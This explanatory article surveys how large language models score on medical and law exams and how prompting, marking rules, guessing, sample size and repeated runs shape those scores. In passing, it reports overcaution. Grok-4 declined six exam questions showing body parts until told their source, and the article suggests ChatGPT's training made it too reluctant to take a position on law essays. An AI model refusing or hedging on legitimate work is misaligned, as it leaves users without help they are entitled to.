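# How large language models perform on university-level exams

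## What goes into an exam score for a language model

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have used university and professional exams to measure what large language models can do. They give a model questions from an exam in medicine, law, economics or physics and mark its answers much as they would a student's. Early models narrowly passed some of these exams and failed others. Leading systems now pass licensing exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do when ChatGPT appeared, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. The reported percentage depends on how the researchers asked the questions, how they marked the answers and whom they compared the model with. Changing any of these can shift it by several points.

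A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the program always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it takes less probable ones more often. Developers then train the model further to answer questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after this second stage. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have also trained to write out long reasoning before answering. *AlphaOne* (2025) traces the approach to OpenAI's o1, from 2024. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes one common training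 method, in which the model attempts problems in mathematics and code, a program checks the answers, and correct attempts earn a reward.

### From the exam paper to the prompt

An item is one exam question, marked on its own. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice items at PhD level in the sciences, includes one about two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The candidate must pick the energy difference at which an observer could clearly tell the two apart: 10⁻⁹, 10⁻¹¹, 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁴ electronvolts. A short-lived state has a blurred energy, and the width of the blur is roughly a constant of nature (6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds) divided by the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, this width is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only the last option is large enough. The other three options are called distractors, meaning wrong answers in a multiple-choice item. Exam writers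 often base a distractor on a common misunderstanding, so that a student who holds it will see an answer that matches.

A researcher gives a model each exam item in a prompt, the text that the model receives. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) placed a short question before each GPQA item and an instruction about the answer's format after it, and ran every item 100 times. When they removed the format instruction, the share of items that OpenAI's GPT-4o got right on all 100 tries fell by 8.6 percentage points. Replacing a polite opening with a commanding one barely changed the overall score, but on individual items it could raise or lower the rate of correct answers by around 60 percentage points.

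Other studies used different prompts. OpenAI put worked examples from a similar exam before each multiple-choice question. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 the questions of the Japanese national medical exam with nothing added. They opened a new chat for each question, except for linked series, and switched off memory and, where possible, web search to keep the models from taking answers from earlier questions or the internet. They couldn't switch off web search in Grok-4, so they could only instruct it not to search.

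Figures are harder to present to a model. Liu and colleagues uploaded them. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice*, Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026) dropped the two image questions from a 337-question practice exam because two of their three models could not take images. OpenAI described the figures in words for questions with written answers. For multiple-choice questions, it gave text-only models a tag with a meaningless file name, and on the statistics exam these models commonly failed by replying that no graph had been provided. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-4 scored 69.1% on an American exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons, and 77.8% once researchers supplied descriptions of the images. The higher score needs some caution, since a person who describes an X-ray well has already done part of the candidate's work.

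### Marking the answer

To mark a multiple-choice question, the marker compares the chosen letter with the official key. Liu and one co-author independently marked the answers to all 793 questions and never disagreed. The marker also needs a rule for refusals. When Grok-4 declined six questions whose images showed identifiable body parts, Liu and colleagues asked again, explaining that the question came from a licensing exam. Bertschmann and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer.

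A short-answer question asks for a number, a phrase or a few sentences. The model has no options to choose from, and the marker has to decide which wordings to accept. An essay question needs an examiner with a rubric, a list of what earns marks. OpenAI hired one or two contractors with relevant experience to grade the writing in essays, and marked other written answers on technical content against the official rubrics. Some researchers now use another language model as the marker, which saves money but adds a source of variation. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one such marker made the same 82 judgements twice and gave the same result in 71 of them.

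Multiple-choice exams dominate this research largely because they are easy to mark. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) gives objectivity as its main reason for using them, but also cites earlier work that found low consistency between multiple-choice results and open-ended answers. A high multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence of how well the same model would do on a written exam in the same subject.

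### What a question demands

A candidate answers a recall question by retrieving a fact, rule or definition, and a problem-solving question by choosing and combining several pieces of knowledge. Many studies sort questions with Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme of educational aims that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom and his colleagues published in 1956. Its revised version has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Recall questions belong to the first level and problem-solving questions mostly to "apply" and above. "Understand" falls in between, so researchers have to decide in each study whether to count it as recall or problem-solving.

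Asking a student how a state's lifetime relates to the width of its energy would test recall. The GPQA item also requires the candidate to notice that the relation applies, work out a width and compare it with four options. Transfer means using knowledge correctly in a situation that differs from those in which one learned it. A student who had met the relation only in atomic physics would show transfer by using it to work out how pure the colour of a very short laser pulse can be.

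One weakness of such labels is that they describe the question but not how the answer was reached. A student who practised the GPQA item last week can reproduce the solution from memory. A model may do the same if its training text contained the item, a problem researchers call contamination.

Difficulty is separate from question type. Item facility is the share of test takers who answer an item correctly, so easy items have high facility. A recall question about an obscure date can have very low facility, while a calculation that every student has drilled may have high facility. Liu and colleagues used answer statistics from a Japanese preparatory school to classify their items as easy if at least 90% of medical students got them right, moderate at 70–89% and difficult below 70%.

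### Accuracy, passing and percentile

Accuracy is the share of items that a candidate gets right. A pass mark is the minimum score needed to pass, and exam boards set it for human candidates. Sometimes the pass mark is simply a minimum accuracy. For example, *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o* uses a Polish specialist exam in gastroenterology with an official pass mark of 60%.

The Japanese exam has more complicated passing rules. In its essential sections, clinical questions earn three points and general questions earn one, and a candidate needs at least 160 points. The remaining 300 questions have a separate passing score, usually around 220. A few questions also contain prohibited options, and candidates who select more than three of these fail regardless of their total score. One candidate can therefore pass while another with the same accuracy fails. A model may also take only part of an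 exam. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) tested a model on the multiple-choice component of the American bar exam, where 58–62% is enough to pass in many states, but only with adequate results on the other components.

A percentile places a score among human candidates, so someone at the 90th percentile did better than about 90% of them. OpenAI reported percentiles for GPT-4 on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for university credit and which are graded from 1 to 5. GPT-4 got a 5 in biology, as do 15% of candidates, so its percentile could be anywhere from the 85th to the 100th. It got a 4 in both chemistry and calculus, which put it between the 71st and 88th percentiles in chemistry but only between the 43rd and 59th in calculus, where more candidates score highly. A percentile also depends on the comparison group, and later researchers disputed OpenAI's estimate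 that GPT-4 reached about the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam.

### Guessing and small papers

Multiple-choice papers give marks for luck. Suppose a candidate knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses blindly among m options on the rest. The expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{m}$$

A candidate who knows half the answers on an exam with five options per question, and guesses the rest, can expect to score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, or 60%, which is exactly the Polish pass mark. With four options, the expected score is 62.5%. On a 100-question exam with five options, luck would typically move the result by about three marks either way, and this candidate would reach 60 slightly more than half the time. Negative marking, which deducts points for wrong answers, can remove the gain from blind guessing.

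However, a model's wrong answers are often better than blind guesses. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, the model's second choice was also strongly associated with the correct answer, which suggests partial knowledge. The formula is therefore more useful as a caution about interpreting a score of 60% than as a measure of how much a given model knows, which it does not provide.

The number of questions on an exam limits how precisely a score measures a model's accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The observed score is an estimate of the model's accuracy over the whole pool. For questions marked right or wrong, the usual standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed accuracy and n is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side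 of p.

This recipe fails on short tests. A model that gets every item right has a standard error of zero, as if no doubt remained. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, intervals of this kind that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 items. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

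$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95%. Take a model that answers 18 of 30 questions correctly. Then p = 0.6 and n = 30, and the formula gives (0.664 ± 0.187)/1.128, or about 42% to 75%. If the pass mark is 60%, the model has passed this particular paper. Whether its accuracy on such questions in general reaches 60% remains open, since the data fit a model well below the mark about as well as one well above it. With 180 right out of 300 the interval would narrow to about 54% to 65%, which still does not settle the matter.

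Even these intervals assume that the questions are independent. Exams often base several questions on one patient or passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

### Asking the same question again

A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Bertschmann and colleagues asked three models the same 335 questions five times over three months in 2023. GPT-4 scored between 80% and 82% every time, but it gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 79% of the questions. From one attempt to the next, 10 to 18 of its answers changed from right to wrong and 12 or 13 changed from wrong to right, so its total score barely changed. Meta's Llama-2 was slightly more consistent, giving the same answer every time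 on 81% of the questions, but it got only about half the exam right.

Newer models also change some of their answers when they retake a test, though some do so more than others. When models took a Chinese nursing exam twice, GPT-4o gave the same answer both times on 70% of items and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 on 87%, according to *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*. Total scores can vary much less. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), scores from five runs of the same test differed by between 0.2 and 1.6 percentage points.

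A single run may therefore be good enough to estimate a total on a few hundred items, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will get a particular question right on another try. Meincke and colleagues show how much the result can depend on the definition of a pass. GPT-4o passed about 47% of the GPQA items if a pass required a correct answer on at least 51 of 100 tries, 36% if it required at least 90, and 30% if it required all 100. The answers varied even with the temperature set to zero. The researchers also note that 30% is not significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing. I think most statisticians would agree that this comparison is too harsh, because someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never get an item right 100 times running.

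Asking a model each question more than once makes its score less uncertain, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from which questions happened to be on the exam, and only more questions will reduce it.

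### One model, one setting, one date

A model's name does not identify what researchers tested, because developers update models without renaming them and users can switch reasoning modes on or off. In OpenAI's own GPT-4 results, the multiple-choice answers came from a snapshot of March 1, 2023, and the written answers from an unfinished one of February 23. Results can also be outdated by the time they are published. The study by Bertschmann and colleagues came out in May 2026 with data from 2023, so its 81% for GPT-4 describes a model that much stronger ones had replaced by then. Liu and colleagues ran their four models within two weeks in August 2025, with reasoning modes on, and found accuracies from 95.6% to 97.2%, too close to distinguish the models with 793 questions.

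Many studies leave out details that readers need. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 studies of language models in radiology, some of which used exam-style tests. Only 27.6% gave the exact model version, 35.8% the date of access and 22.8% how many times the researchers asked each question. Full prompts appeared in 41.1%. That share was lower among studies published after a reporting checklist came out in July 2024 than among earlier ones, but the review covers only the first five months after the checklist.

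## Medical exams

Researchers put medical exam questions to ChatGPT within weeks of its release, and the early results that made headlines came from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a series of three exams, called Steps, towards a licence to practise medicine in the United States. The Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) run it, according to USMLE (2024). Students usually take Step 1 in the second year of medical school and answer up to 280 multiple-choice questions on the basic sciences behind health and disease. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (CK), taken in the third or fourth year, has up to 318 multiple-choice questions on caring for patients under supervision. Step 3 comes after the start of hospital training and takes two days, with about 412 multiple-choice questions and 13 computer simulations of cases, each with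 a limit of 10 or 20 minutes.

Many of the questions describe a patient and take more than one step to answer. *In-depth analysis of ChatGPT's performance based on specific signaling words and phrases* (Knoedler, Knoedler and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a bank of practice questions for Step 1. A woman who is planning a pregnancy wants to lower the risk of a neural tube defect, and the candidate must say which process in the body depends on the vitamin she should take. No option names a vitamin, so the candidate has to work out that she needs folate and then recall that cells use it to make nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. Some of the wrong options describe what other vitamins do, so a candidate who identifies folate but doesn't know its function can't easily rule them out.

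Most studies of language models use 60% as an approximate USMLE pass mark. The programme reports Step 2 CK and Step 3 on a three-digit scale and Step 1 only as pass or fail, and it adjusts for differences in difficulty between versions of an exam. It also revises the standard occasionally, and announced a rise from 214 to 218 in *Change to Step 2 CK Passing Standard Begins July 1, 2025* (2025). First-time candidates from accredited American schools average about two standard deviations above the pass mark, according to Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*. If their scores follow a bell curve, someone exactly on the pass mark is in roughly the bottom 2% or 3% of that group.

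Yaneva and colleagues at the NBME point out that none of the early studies used a real USMLE, because the organisers keep its questions secret. Researchers relied on substitutes: sample questions from the USMLE website, self-assessments that the NBME sells, commercial question banks such as AMBOSS, and MedQA, a public dataset gathered mostly from test-preparation sites. Some are harder than the exam and some easier, so a score of 60% does not mean the same thing on all of them.

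### The first ChatGPT studies

In February 2023, two groups published scores for the original ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, started with 376 sample questions from the USMLE website, which the organisers had released in June 2022, after ChatGPT's training text ended. They dropped questions with images or graphs and gave ChatGPT the remaining 350 or so in three formats: as printed, as printed with a request to justify the choice, and as open questions without the options. Two physicians marked the answers independently, and a third settled disagreements.

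ChatGPT scored 55.8% on USMLE Step 1, 59.1% on Step 2 CK and 61.3% on Step 3 when given the questions in their original multiple-choice format. Kung and colleagues took the pass mark to be about 60% and concluded that ChatGPT performed at or near it on all three exams. However, these scores exclude answers that the markers judged indeterminate. If those answers count as wrong, the scores fall to 36.1%, 56.9% and 55.7%, which means that ChatGPT gave no clear answer to about 35% of the Step 1 questions. The Step 1 score falls even further in the open-ended format, from 75.0% to 45.4%. Students get no mark for a USMLE question they leave blank, and Yaneva and colleagues objected that under this rule none of the multiple-choice scores reaches 60%.

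Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023), in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, tested the December 15, 2022 version of ChatGPT on four sets of questions. Two were free 120-question practice sets from the NBME. The researchers removed questions with images or with answers in a table, leaving 87 for Step 1 and 102 for Step 2 CK. The other two sets each had 100 questions from AMBOSS. ChatGPT scored 64.4% on Step 1 and 57.8% on Step 2 CK with the NBME questions, but only 44% and 42% with the AMBOSS questions. When the researchers added the hint that AMBOSS offers to students who are stuck, the AMBOSS Step 1 score rose to 56%.

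Gilson and colleagues also used 60% as the pass mark and wrote that ChatGPT had achieved the equivalent of a passing score for a third-year medical student. They based this on 56 correct answers out of 87. The Wilson interval runs from 54% to 74%, so the set was too small to show whether the model's accuracy was above 60%.

ChatGPT gave 74 wrong answers on the NBME sets and explained its choice each time. In 51 of them it made a logical error, meaning it had the relevant facts but drew the wrong conclusion. In one case it noted that a young woman had trouble taking pills regularly but still recommended oral contraceptives over an intrauterine device. Errors of information occurred in 42 answers, some of which also contained a logical error. Only three answers involved a mistake in arithmetic or statistics.

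Yaneva and colleagues repeated the test because the two groups had reached quite different Step 1 scores using much the same official questions. In February and March 2023 they gave ChatGPT all 377 sample questions three times each, including the text of those with images. They marked a response correct only if it picked the official answer and no other. ChatGPT scored above 60% in every run on Steps 1 and 2 CK, but in only one of three runs on Step 3, where the sample questions were easier than those on a real exam. It also switched between right and wrong answers between runs on 20% of the questions. It did worst on what the USMLE calls practice-based learning, which includes biostatistics, epidemiology and research ethics, answering about a third of those questions correctly, compared with two thirds in other areas.

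Yaneva and colleagues considered these results consistent with a pass on the multiple-choice papers of Steps 1 and 2 CK, but not on Step 3. This seems a fair reading, and is more favourable to ChatGPT than the exam organisers' statement in February that there was insufficient evidence that AI could pass (USMLE, 2023). The organisers objected that the studies had left out pictures, heart sounds and the simulations.

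### GPT-4

Results for GPT-4 soon removed the doubt about whether a model could pass. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) appeared in March 2023, the month OpenAI released the model. Four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft and one at OpenAI. They tested GPT-4 on 2,173 questions from the NBME's self-assessments and on the 376 sample questions. Without worked examples in the prompt, it scored 83.8% on the self-assessments and 84.3% on the sample questions, while GPT-3.5 scored 49.1% and 56.9%. With five worked examples, GPT-4 scored 86.7% on both. The paper's introduction gives 86.7% as the score without examples, but its tables show that it is the score with five.

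The results on the official sample questions, in the printed multiple-choice format, compare as follows.

| Study | Model | Handling of unclear answers and images | Step 1 | Step 2 CK | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Omits both | 55.8% | 59.1% | 61.3% |
| Kung and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Counts unclear answers as wrong, omits image questions | 36.1% | 56.9% | 55.7% |
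| Gilson and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Omits image questions | 64.4% | 57.8% | not tested |
| Yaneva and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Counts unclear answers as wrong, keeps image questions | 60.8–64.2% | 67.5–71.7% | 58.4–63.5% |
| Nori and colleagues | GPT-4, no examples | Forces a choice, keeps image questions | 80.7% | 81.7% | 89.8% |

Part of the difference between the rows comes from the method. Nori and colleagues limited the model's output to one token and steered it towards the letters of the options, so it could not give an indeterminate answer. This is closer to exam conditions than the free conversation that Kung and colleagues recorded, since students also have to choose a letter. But the restriction cannot explain most of GPT-4's lead, because GPT-3.5 answered under the same restriction and still scored about 27 to 35 points lower.

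The version of GPT-4 in this study could not process images, so the researchers left the pictures out but kept the questions that referred to them. On the self-assessments, it got 68% of those questions right, compared with 86% of the text-only ones. One of the image questions describes a man who has had heartburn for ten years after late or spicy meals, and refers to a photograph of his oesophagus. GPT-4 chose the right cause from the history alone. Some image questions can evidently be answered without the image, at least by a candidate who knows which condition is most common.

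These results also suggest roughly how much leaving out such questions raises a model's score. The gain is less than three points for GPT-4 on the self-assessments and between three and six points for ChatGPT on Step 1 in the tests by Yaneva and colleagues. The latter is enough to turn a borderline score into a fairly comfortable one.

### Pooled results and what they hide

*Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2024) collected 45 studies of national licensing exams from 17 countries and regions. The pooled accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 58% for GPT-3.5 (95% confidence interval 53–63%) and 81% for GPT-4 (78–84%). *Evaluating the Potential and Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5 and 4.0* (Jaleel, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) found similar accuracy on licensing exams, at 60.8% for GPT-3.5 and 81.8% for GPT-4.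 On exams that doctors take during specialist training, the pooled figures were lower, at 57.7% and 72.2%. The two reviews drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement on licensing exams is weaker evidence than it appears.

Exam language affected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differently. GPT-4 averaged 86% on exams from English-speaking countries and 80% on other countries' exams in their original language, while GPT-3.5 scored about the same on both. Translation gives a cleaner comparison because the questions stay the same. In one study, GPT-3.5's score rose from 35.7% to 61.4% when researchers translated 1,105 questions into English, and in another it rose from 56% to 76%. GPT-4 gained fewer than nine percentage points in every such study, and usually fewer than five. Its lower scores on other countries' exams therefore probably have more to do with content than with language. Liu and colleagues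 note that countries differ in medical law and ethics, and that some East Asian exams cover traditional medicine. On one Japanese exam, ChatGPT chose euthanasia, which is illegal in Japan.

Only four of the 45 studies compared open-ended with multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT did significantly worse on the open-ended questions in two studies and slightly better in a third. In the fourth, its answers to ten short questions all received an A. Accuracy on questions with images ranged from 13% to 100%, but the 100% came from only three questions. On 108 image questions from Japan, GPT-4 scored 68% with the images and 72% without them, so the images did not measurably help it at that stage. GPT-3.5 was less accurate on longer questions in the two studies that checked, while length made no significant difference to GPT-4's accuracy in three studies.

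A pooled percentage is hard to interpret when the exams are so different. I², the share of the variation between studies that exceeds what chance in sampling would produce, was 95% for GPT-3.5 and 93% for GPT-4. GPT-4's pooled 81% includes a score of about 52% on a Korean exam and a perfect score on a British set of 20 questions. Liu and colleagues count GPT-4 as passing in 26 of 29 cases, but only 17 of those studies reported a pass, while the other nine reported "satisfactory performance". For GPT-3.5, the figure of 10 in 26 includes four studies that reported only satisfactory performance.

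Jaleel and colleagues included an even wider range of studies, so an average across them does not represent performance on any real exam. The studies include a set of 80 practice questions on communication and ethics labelled as USMLE, a test in which pathologists judged free-text answers, and a study in which ChatGPT wrote exam questions instead of answering them.

Differences in prompting also make scores harder to compare. In the review by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 averaged 68% in studies that first gave it an instruction, such as to act as an experienced clinician, and 54% in studies that did not. The studies used different exams, so the 14-point gap does not measure the effect of the prompts. Two research groups asked ChatGPT whether it was sure of answers it had got wrong, and it then got up to 88.9% and 84% of those questions right. The follow-up question itself revealed that the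 first answer was wrong, which is help that no exam candidate receives.

Model updates make the averages even harder to interpret. In November 2023 OpenAI announced that it had moved GPT-4's training cutoff (the date its training text ends) from September 2021 to April 2023, and more than half of the 45 studies do not give exact test dates. OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 in ChatGPT. The pooled figures are best read as a record of 2023. *Opportunities, challenges, and future directions of large language models, including ChatGPT* (Xu, Chen and Miao, 2024) found that in that year ChatGPT passed most countries' exams by a small margin and did not exceed 95% on any of the licensing exams.

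### Where GPT-3.5 lost marks on Step 1

Small question sets are a poor measure of performance on particular topics, so Knoedler and colleagues used a much larger one. In June 2023 they took 2,729 Step 1 practice questions from AMBOSS, removed 352 with images, and typed the remaining 2,377 into GPT-3.5, each in a new chat. It answered 2,351 and got 55.8% of those right, compared with an average of 58.2% for AMBOSS users.

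The 60% line does not carry over to a question bank. The average user scored below it, although by the researchers' figures about 80% of all candidates passed the real Step 1 in 2023. This is probably both because the practice questions are harder than the exam and because people answer them before they have finished studying.

ChatGPT's accuracy fell as questions got harder for users. On the Step 1 questions, the rank correlation between difficulty and ChatGPT's success was −0.306, where −1 means the two orderings are exactly opposite and 0 means they are unrelated. A companion study on Step 2 CK, *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT's Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions*, found almost the same correlation, −0.285, and an accuracy of 57.7%. The decline is easier to see when the Step 1 questions are grouped by the share of users who got them right.

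| Share of users correct | ChatGPT | Users' average |
|---|---|---|
| 81–100% | 79.9% | 87.0% |
| 61–80% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| 41–60% | 46.2% | 50.9% |
| 21–40% | 34.8% | 33.4% |
| 0–20% | 25.9% | 16.3% |

ChatGPT did worse than users on the easier questions and better on the hardest. Knoedler and colleagues suggest that hard questions exploit human biases that a model does not share. A simpler explanation is that the hardest band contains only questions that users mostly got wrong. Their average there is below the 20% expected from blind guessing among five options. Any candidate who makes somewhat different mistakes will do better than users in that band and, for the same reason, worse in the easiest one. The table is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT was especially good at difficult material.

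By topic, ChatGPT did best on behavioural health, with 77.9%, and worst on the cardiovascular system, with 44.7%. The study also reports a strength in serology (blood tests for antibodies and the like), where ChatGPT got 61.1% of questions right against 53.8% of all others, and a weakness in electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), where it got 42.9% right against 55.6% of all others. Knoedler and colleagues describe serology as a topic where ChatGPT outperformed human test takers, but these figures only compare the model's scores on different questions, and serology may have been easier for everyone. The researchers also checked at least 17 words and phrases, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

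### Results from 2025 and 2026

Scores on AMBOSS questions give a rough measure of progress since then, because they can be compared with the average user's score. In *Comparing Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Medical Training* (2025), a later ChatGPT model scored 88.8% on Step 1 and Step 2 practice questions, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 78.7%. Users averaged 57.0%, close to the 58.2% in the earlier study, so the questions were probably about as hard. In about two years, ChatGPT went from slightly below the average user to more than 30 points above. The gap between the two models was wider on Step 1 topics than on Step 2 topics. The researchers attributed this to the ChatGPT model's broader medical knowledge. Its training data also ran seven months later than DeepSeek's.

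Reasoning models have scored higher on national licensing exams. The four 2025 models that Liu and colleagues tested on the Japanese exam each made between 22 and 35 mistakes on 793 questions, including those with images. In an earlier study, GPT-4 had failed a version of this exam with a score of 67%. All four newer models scored above the 95% that some researchers had proposed as the minimum for a dependable teaching tool. On Spain's 2024 exam for entry to specialist training, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 almost matched the consensus of expert instructors, according to *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance on the 2024 Spanish Competitive Medical Specialty* (2026).

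The Japanese licensing exam is the clearest case of a medical exam on which scores are so close to the maximum that a better model could score only slightly higher. Scores on USMLE practice questions were not quite that high in the 2025 comparison, but the ChatGPT model tested had training data only up to May 2024, and stronger models have appeared since.

Results on specialist exams are more uneven. *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams* (2025) reports this result for 702 multiple-choice questions, in a field where GPT-3.5 had answered only about half correctly. By contrast, *Performance of generative artificial intelligence in oral and maxillofacial radiology* (2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 76.5% of 149 questions correctly on the Japanese board exam in that field, compared with 67.8% for GPT-4 and 40.3% for GPT-3.5. GPT-5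 passed the 2020, 2021 and 2022 exams.

Course exams at medical schools have received much less attention than licensing exams, although they allow a better comparison with students because everyone taking a final has just taken the same course, while AMBOSS users may be at any stage of their studies. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Six Large Language Models on Four Core Medical School* (Zheng, 2026) tested six models on finals in surgery and in musculoskeletal, digestive and respiratory diseases, with 100 multiple-choice questions per course. Each model answered every question three times, and the comparison group was 312 medical students. The dataset's public description, from July 2026, gives the design but not the scores, so the evidence that models now outperform medical students still comes mainly from licensing exams and question banks.

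## Law school and bar exams

Written answers count for much more in law exams than in medical licensing exams. Most American states require law graduates to pass a bar exam before they can practise, and many use the Uniform Bar Exam. It takes 12 hours over two days and is scored out of 400, as Katz, Bommarito and colleagues explain in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024).

Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, which candidates answer in six hours. Six half-hour essay questions carry another 120 points. Each describes a situation in about a page and asks three or four subquestions about it. The last 80 points come from the performance test, which has two 90-minute assignments. The candidate gets a file of facts and a small library of legal sources, and writes something a lawyer might write, such as a memo. The candidate must rely on these sources even if they contradict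 real law. A strong result on one part can generally make up for a weak one on another. The pass mark varies by state from 260 to 273, and 270 is enough in most. About one in five candidates fails on the first attempt.

Law school finals often give less guidance. In a typical question, students read a long story and advise someone in it, without being told what the legal issues are. They must first find the issues, which is called issue spotting. For each issue, they then state the rule, apply it to the facts and draw a conclusion. American law students learn this order as IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion).

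Suppose the question on an exam is whether a departing worker can stay on the company health plan, and the story mentions in passing that the employer has only a few staff. That detail settles the question, because federal law gives workers this right only at employers above a certain size. A student who knows the rule but overlooks the number of staff will write a well-organised answer and get it wrong. Professors usually grade finals on a curve, which roughly fixes the spread of grades in a class, so a grade shows how a student did compared with classmates.

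### Four finals at Minnesota

Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, gave the December 15, 2022 version of ChatGPT the final exams of four courses at the University of Minnesota, with 95 multiple-choice and 12 essay questions in total. One of the four professors produced the answers with standard prompts and formatted them like a student's. The other three marked them without knowing which exam in the pile was ChatGPT's. The taxation exam needed no blind marking because it was all multiple choice.

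| Course | Questions | Grade | Class rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional law | Essays and multiple choice | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee benefits | Essays | B- | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | Multiple choice | C- | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | Essays and multiple choice | C- | 75th of 75 |

The average grade was a C+. A student with such grades throughout law school would graduate, but would be on academic probation. The class ranks are more informative than the passing grades, because the professors graded to an average of about B+ and rarely gave a D or an F.

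ChatGPT's essays were on average at the 17th percentile of the class and its multiple-choice answers at the 7th. Arithmetic was one reason for the low multiple-choice result. On the taxation exam, ChatGPT got 8 of the 29 mathematical questions right, about what random guessing among four options would produce, but 16 of the other 31. When asked to reason before choosing, it got 44 of the 95 multiple-choice questions right, compared with 51 when it gave only a letter, though the difference was not statistically significant.

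ChatGPT's essays were clearly written and mostly stated the law correctly. In the employee benefits course, it explained a notoriously difficult provision of federal benefits law, citing both the statute and the relevant Supreme Court cases, and beat the class average on one technical question. Its main weakness was issue spotting. On the constitutional law question designed to test this, it clearly identified one of five issues. It also missed a point about a small employer on the employee benefits exam.

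When ChatGPT did find the right rule, it often failed to apply it. In torts, it wrote that liability would depend on whether the defendant had caused the injury, but did not assess whether the facts showed this. Choi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training had made it too reluctant to take a position.

Some of the lost marks had other causes. ChatGPT raised procedural due process, which is a central topic in constitutional law but was not one in this course. A student who had attended the classes would have known to leave it out. For very long questions, the researchers had ChatGPT summarise the facts because it could only keep track of a limited amount of text. They note that this reduced the factual detail in its answers. Issue spotting depends on such details, so the workaround may have made ChatGPT look worse at it than it was.

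### GPT-4's score of 297

Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 all three parts of the Uniform Bar Exam. Two of them had predicted in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* that a model might pass the multiple-choice part within 18 months. GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with 49.2% for ChatGPT and about 68% for human candidates. OpenAI checked its training data for the exam questions and did not find them.

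GPT-4 scored 88.1% in contracts, where students averaged 70%, but only 64.9% in torts, where they averaged 71%. When asked to rank the four options, it put the correct answer last in about 15% of the torts questions.

GPT-4 averaged 4.2 points out of 6 on the essays and the performance test, where 4 is usually a passing score. On the performance test, it largely managed to set aside the real law it had learned and work only from the sources provided, which the researchers had expected a model to find difficult. On the essays, it made serious mistakes about how to divide the assets of an invalid trust, the jurisdiction of federal courts, and the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that many lawyers consider among the hardest in law.

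The researchers gave GPT-4 the subquestions in the written parts one at a time, after finding that this produced more detailed answers. This made the written parts somewhat easier than they are for a human candidate, who has to divide time and space between the subquestions. Bar exam essay questions also point towards the issues, so a good result on them is weaker evidence of issue spotting than a good result on a law school final.

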